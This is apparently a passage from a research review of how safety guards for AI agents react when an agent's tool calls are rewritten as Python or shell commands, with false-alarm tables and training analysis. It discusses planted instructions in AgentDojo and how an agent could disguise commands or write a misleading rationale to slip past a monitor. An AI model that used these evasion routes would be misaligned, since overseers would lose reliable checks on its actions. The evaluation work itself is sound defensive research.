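Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 steps from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm and rewrote each step's proposed action as Python and as a shell command, leaving everything else unchanged. A program wrote these versions, and all of them passed the round-trip check described earlier. In other versions, they removed the rationale or replaced the call with an English sentence. A language model wrote those sentences, and only other models checked them.

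One control was the trailing space mentioned earlier. The other added an unused definition of `execute_python` to the tool list, because the code versions also add a tool. The unused definition alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 percentage points.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the effect of a format as the share of labels that changed in the rewritten version minus the share that changed in the matching control. The shell version changed 19.4% of TS-Guard's labels on AgentDojo and the control changed 3.8%, so the effect was 15.6 percentage points. They committed to this analysis before running any of the rewritten versions.

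They count eleven guards, but one is Gemini 3.8 Flash run a second time without the user's request. The next table shows results for the ten different guards on AgentDojo's 868 harmless and 352 unsafe actions. Changes are in percentage points relative to the JSON version, with no control subtracted.

| Guard | Harmless flagged, JSON | Change as Python | Change as shell | Unsafe caught, JSON | Change as shell |
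|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | 31% | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 100% | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | 91% | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | 88% | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 99% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0 | +2.5 | 99% | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | 90% | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | 97% | +0.6 |
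| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 100% | 0 |

The first five are specialised agent guards, and the rest are general models given a prompt from Mou and colleagues. Four of the five specialised guards had false-alarm rates 21 to 47 points higher on shell commands, while StepGuard's rate barely changed. The error rates of the two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed by at most 3.4 points in any version on either dataset.

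The results for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are weaker evidence than those for the other two specialised guards, TS-Guard and StepGuard, which were designed to judge single steps. The first three were built to judge whole plans or logs, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps, and these guards performed poorly even on JSON. Of the other two, only TS-Guard was sensitive to the format.

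### More false alarms, few new misses

TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% when actions were written as JSON to 29% when they were written as shell commands. It blocked 196 harmless actions that it had allowed as JSON, and allowed about 12 that it had blocked as JSON. Its recall rose by 6.6 points, but its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless actions allowed, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. The false-alarm rate rose more, by 37.8 points, on 4,826 steps from ASB, a benchmark that supplied much of TS-Guard's training data. Recall on those steps rose by 1.5 points.

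Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard became worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. That may be right, but a lower threshold would also raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and could reduce balanced accuracy. Comparing the JSON and shell versions at the same false-alarm rate would show whether recalibration could fix the problem.

False alarms add up over a task. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, an agent on AgentDojo made about four calls per task. If TS-Guard's errors were independent, it would block at least one action in

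1 − 0.922⁴ = 28%

of harmless tasks with JSON calls, and 1 − 0.71⁴ = 75% with shell commands.

How much a guard reduces the number of tasks an agent completes depends on what happens after a block. Mou and colleagues compared two systems that used TS-Guard to protect a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. The agent completed 20.8% of users' tasks when the system stopped at a warning, and 42.8% when the system returned the warning and TS-Guard's explanation to the agent so it could try something else. About 1% of attacks succeeded with either system. The first system also used a second detector, which may account for some of the difference.

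The shell version caused very few new misses. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard and Safiron each missed 3 of the 352 unsafe actions that they had caught as JSON, StepGuard missed one, and AgentDoG and ShieldAgent missed none. With chat prompts, by contrast, guards such as WildGuard missed most harmful requests written as code.

A chat guard may receive only the rewritten prompt, but these guards also received the user's request, the history and the rationale in plain words. The command still contained the tool's name and all the argument values. In AgentDojo, the planted instruction appears in the history, which the rewriting did not change. An agent that deliberately disguised a command could cause many more misses.

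The evidence on misses is less complete for AgentHarm. Demirkiran and Ernstberger state that they count controversial actions as unsafe, which gives 512 unsafe steps, but their recall figures are consistent with a total of only about 205. When the actions were written as shell commands, Safiron changed its label on about 138 of the 512 steps. If only two of those changes were new misses, as their table lists, its recall would have risen by about 26 points, but the published rise is 17.7 points. The recall figures therefore probably cover only the clearly unsafe actions.

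### Why shell commands set off TS-Guard

An unfamiliar format alone does not explain TS-Guard's false alarms. Its false-alarm rate on AgentDojo did not change when it was given the English sentences, which contain no JSON and no tool name and so differ from its training data at least as much as the shell commands do.

TS-Guard may instead treat shell commands as a sign of danger, perhaps because they appeared mostly in unsafe training examples. It may also react to the name `execute_bash`. The controls cannot separate these explanations because they add a definition of `execute_python`, which the action never uses, rather than `execute_bash`. Sending the same command through a tool with a neutral name, such as `run_action`, would show how much of the effect comes from the name.

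### The agent's rationale

Removing the "Thought" line also changed many labels, but the effect differed between guards. On AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG and 5.0 for Nemotron, perhaps because these guards had used the rationale to recognise a harmless purpose. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell by 3.2 points, and recall hardly changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger attribute the fall to the removal of rationales that repeat the planted instruction, which can make a harmless action look suspicious.

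They then tested whether a guard gets an action's purpose from the rationale. When Gemini was given the user's request, removing the rationale did not lower its recall on AgentHarm. Without the request, removing the rationale lowered recall by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4). Gemini therefore seems to get the purpose from either the request or the rationale. The researchers ran this control only on Gemini, so the result cannot explain the specialised guards' false alarms.

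Relying on the rationale is risky because the agent writes it. An agent that has followed a planted instruction could describe a harmful action as routine. The test removed true rationales but did not add false ones, so it did not measure this risk.

### Whether StepGuard's training explains its stability

Zheng and colleagues generated StepGuard's training data in groups of related examples. For each group, language models did the following:

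1. Plan a task with exactly one unsafe action, and simulate the agent's calls and the tools' results.
2. Keep everything before the unsafe action, and write two safe continuations. In one the agent declines the action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task safely.
3. Write a separate harmless task that uses the same tools.

In the bakery example, a supplier's message might contain an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. In the unsafe version the agent sends the list, while in a safe version it ignores the message and orders flour. Both versions have the same history, so the guard has to judge the action itself. The separate harmless task keeps the guard from treating a tool's name as evidence of harm. Adding such tasks raised F1 on the AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2.

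This contrastive training is a plausible reason for StepGuard's stability, since a guard that relies less on tool names should react less to `execute_bash`. But the training data also included a `shell_command` tool, one of 15 sensitive tools for which Zheng and colleagues matched each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool. StepGuard may therefore handle shell commands well because it trained on both harmful and harmless ones, the balance recommended earlier for reformatted prompts.

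A further possibility is the final stage of training, which directly targets over-blocking. It gives more weight to whichever class the guard gets wrong more often. Leaving out some adjustments, the weight on harmless examples is

1 + λ × max(accuracy on unsafe − accuracy on harmless, 0),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. After the first stage of training, StepGuard labeled 91.1% of unsafe and 69.3% of harmless examples correctly. With λ = 1, harmless examples would count 1.22 times as much as unsafe ones. The final guard reached 86.4% and 78.4%. With the same method but no such weighting, it reached 88.3% and 75.3%.

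Size and input format are unlikely to be the reason. Like StepGuard, AgentDoG has 4 billion parameters and receives the action as a parsed record of the tool and its arguments, yet its false alarms rose by 30 points. To find the cause, researchers could retrain StepGuard without the matched continuations, `shell_command` or the class weighting, and test each version on the shell commands. Zheng and colleagues tested some of these changes, but not on rewritten actions.

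StepGuard's labels were not fully stable on AgentHarm, where the shell version changed 10.5% of them, compared with 6.9% in the control, although the changes largely cancelled out in the error rates. StepGuard also flagged 32% of AgentHarm's harmless actions when they were written as JSON, so its labels there were fairly consistent but not very accurate.

### Skill with structured data

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that guards misjudge agent actions mainly because they have trouble reading structured data, rather than trouble recognising harm. They tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guards on over 1,000 agent logs. They made the unsafe logs by editing successful harmless ones, for example by planting an instruction or putting a password into a call that did not need it.

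Accuracy on these logs correlated strongly (about 0.8) with performance at detecting false statements in text generated from JSON data. It correlated less with performance on a coding benchmark (0.63) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05).

These figures do not establish that skill with structured data makes a guard more accurate. A more capable model may do better at both tasks for other reasons, and Chen and colleagues did not vary the format of the logs. Seven of their 12 risk types are faults such as a missing data type, an invented tool name or an outdated tool, so the benchmark partly measures the ability to check structured data. The jailbreak score measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a different skill from spotting harm in someone else's actions.

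The number of models is also small. If the calculation used all 13 general models, a correlation of 0.79 would have a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.93, and a correlation of 0.05 would have an interval of about −0.5 to 0.6. Several of the models belong to the same family, which makes the estimates even less certain.

One of the study's own results also counts against the explanation. Qwen3-14B had a balanced accuracy of 48%, no better than guessing, when it labeled each log safe or unsafe, but it reached 84% on the same kind of logs when it chose between "benign" and four kinds of risk. It could evidently read the JSON well enough, so its poor result with two labels must have had another cause.

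ToolRosetta tests a controlled change of format, which TraceSafe does not. The general models it tested were mostly stable, as the explanation predicts, but so was StepGuard, a small specialised guard. A useful next test would be to run Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for Mou and colleagues' TS-Guard, on the same shell commands. If it raised few extra false alarms, TS-Guard's sensitivity would have come from the guard's training rather than from a lack of skill with structured data.

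### Restoring the original call

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also wrote a 40-line parser that turns the Python or shell string back into a JSON call before the guard reads it. This removes the format effect completely because the guard receives the original text, as it does when a Base64 prompt is decoded first.

The parser depends on the simple form of the test commands, each of which calls one known tool with fixed arguments. An agent could equally write:

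```bash
for item in flour yeast; do
  order_item --item "$item" --kg 25
done
```

This places two orders, and the parser would have to work through the loop to recover them. Ordinary commands that move files or download pages may have no matching JSON call. A developer can convert the calls the parser recognises back to JSON and send the rest to a guard that handles shell commands well, but should measure false alarms on those commands separately.

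The test used a single style for each format and ran each guard once per version. It didn't cover combined commands, values stored in variables or whole scripts, which real agents also write. The increases of 21 to 47 points are too large to be noise from single runs, but they could be quite different for commands that agents write themselves.
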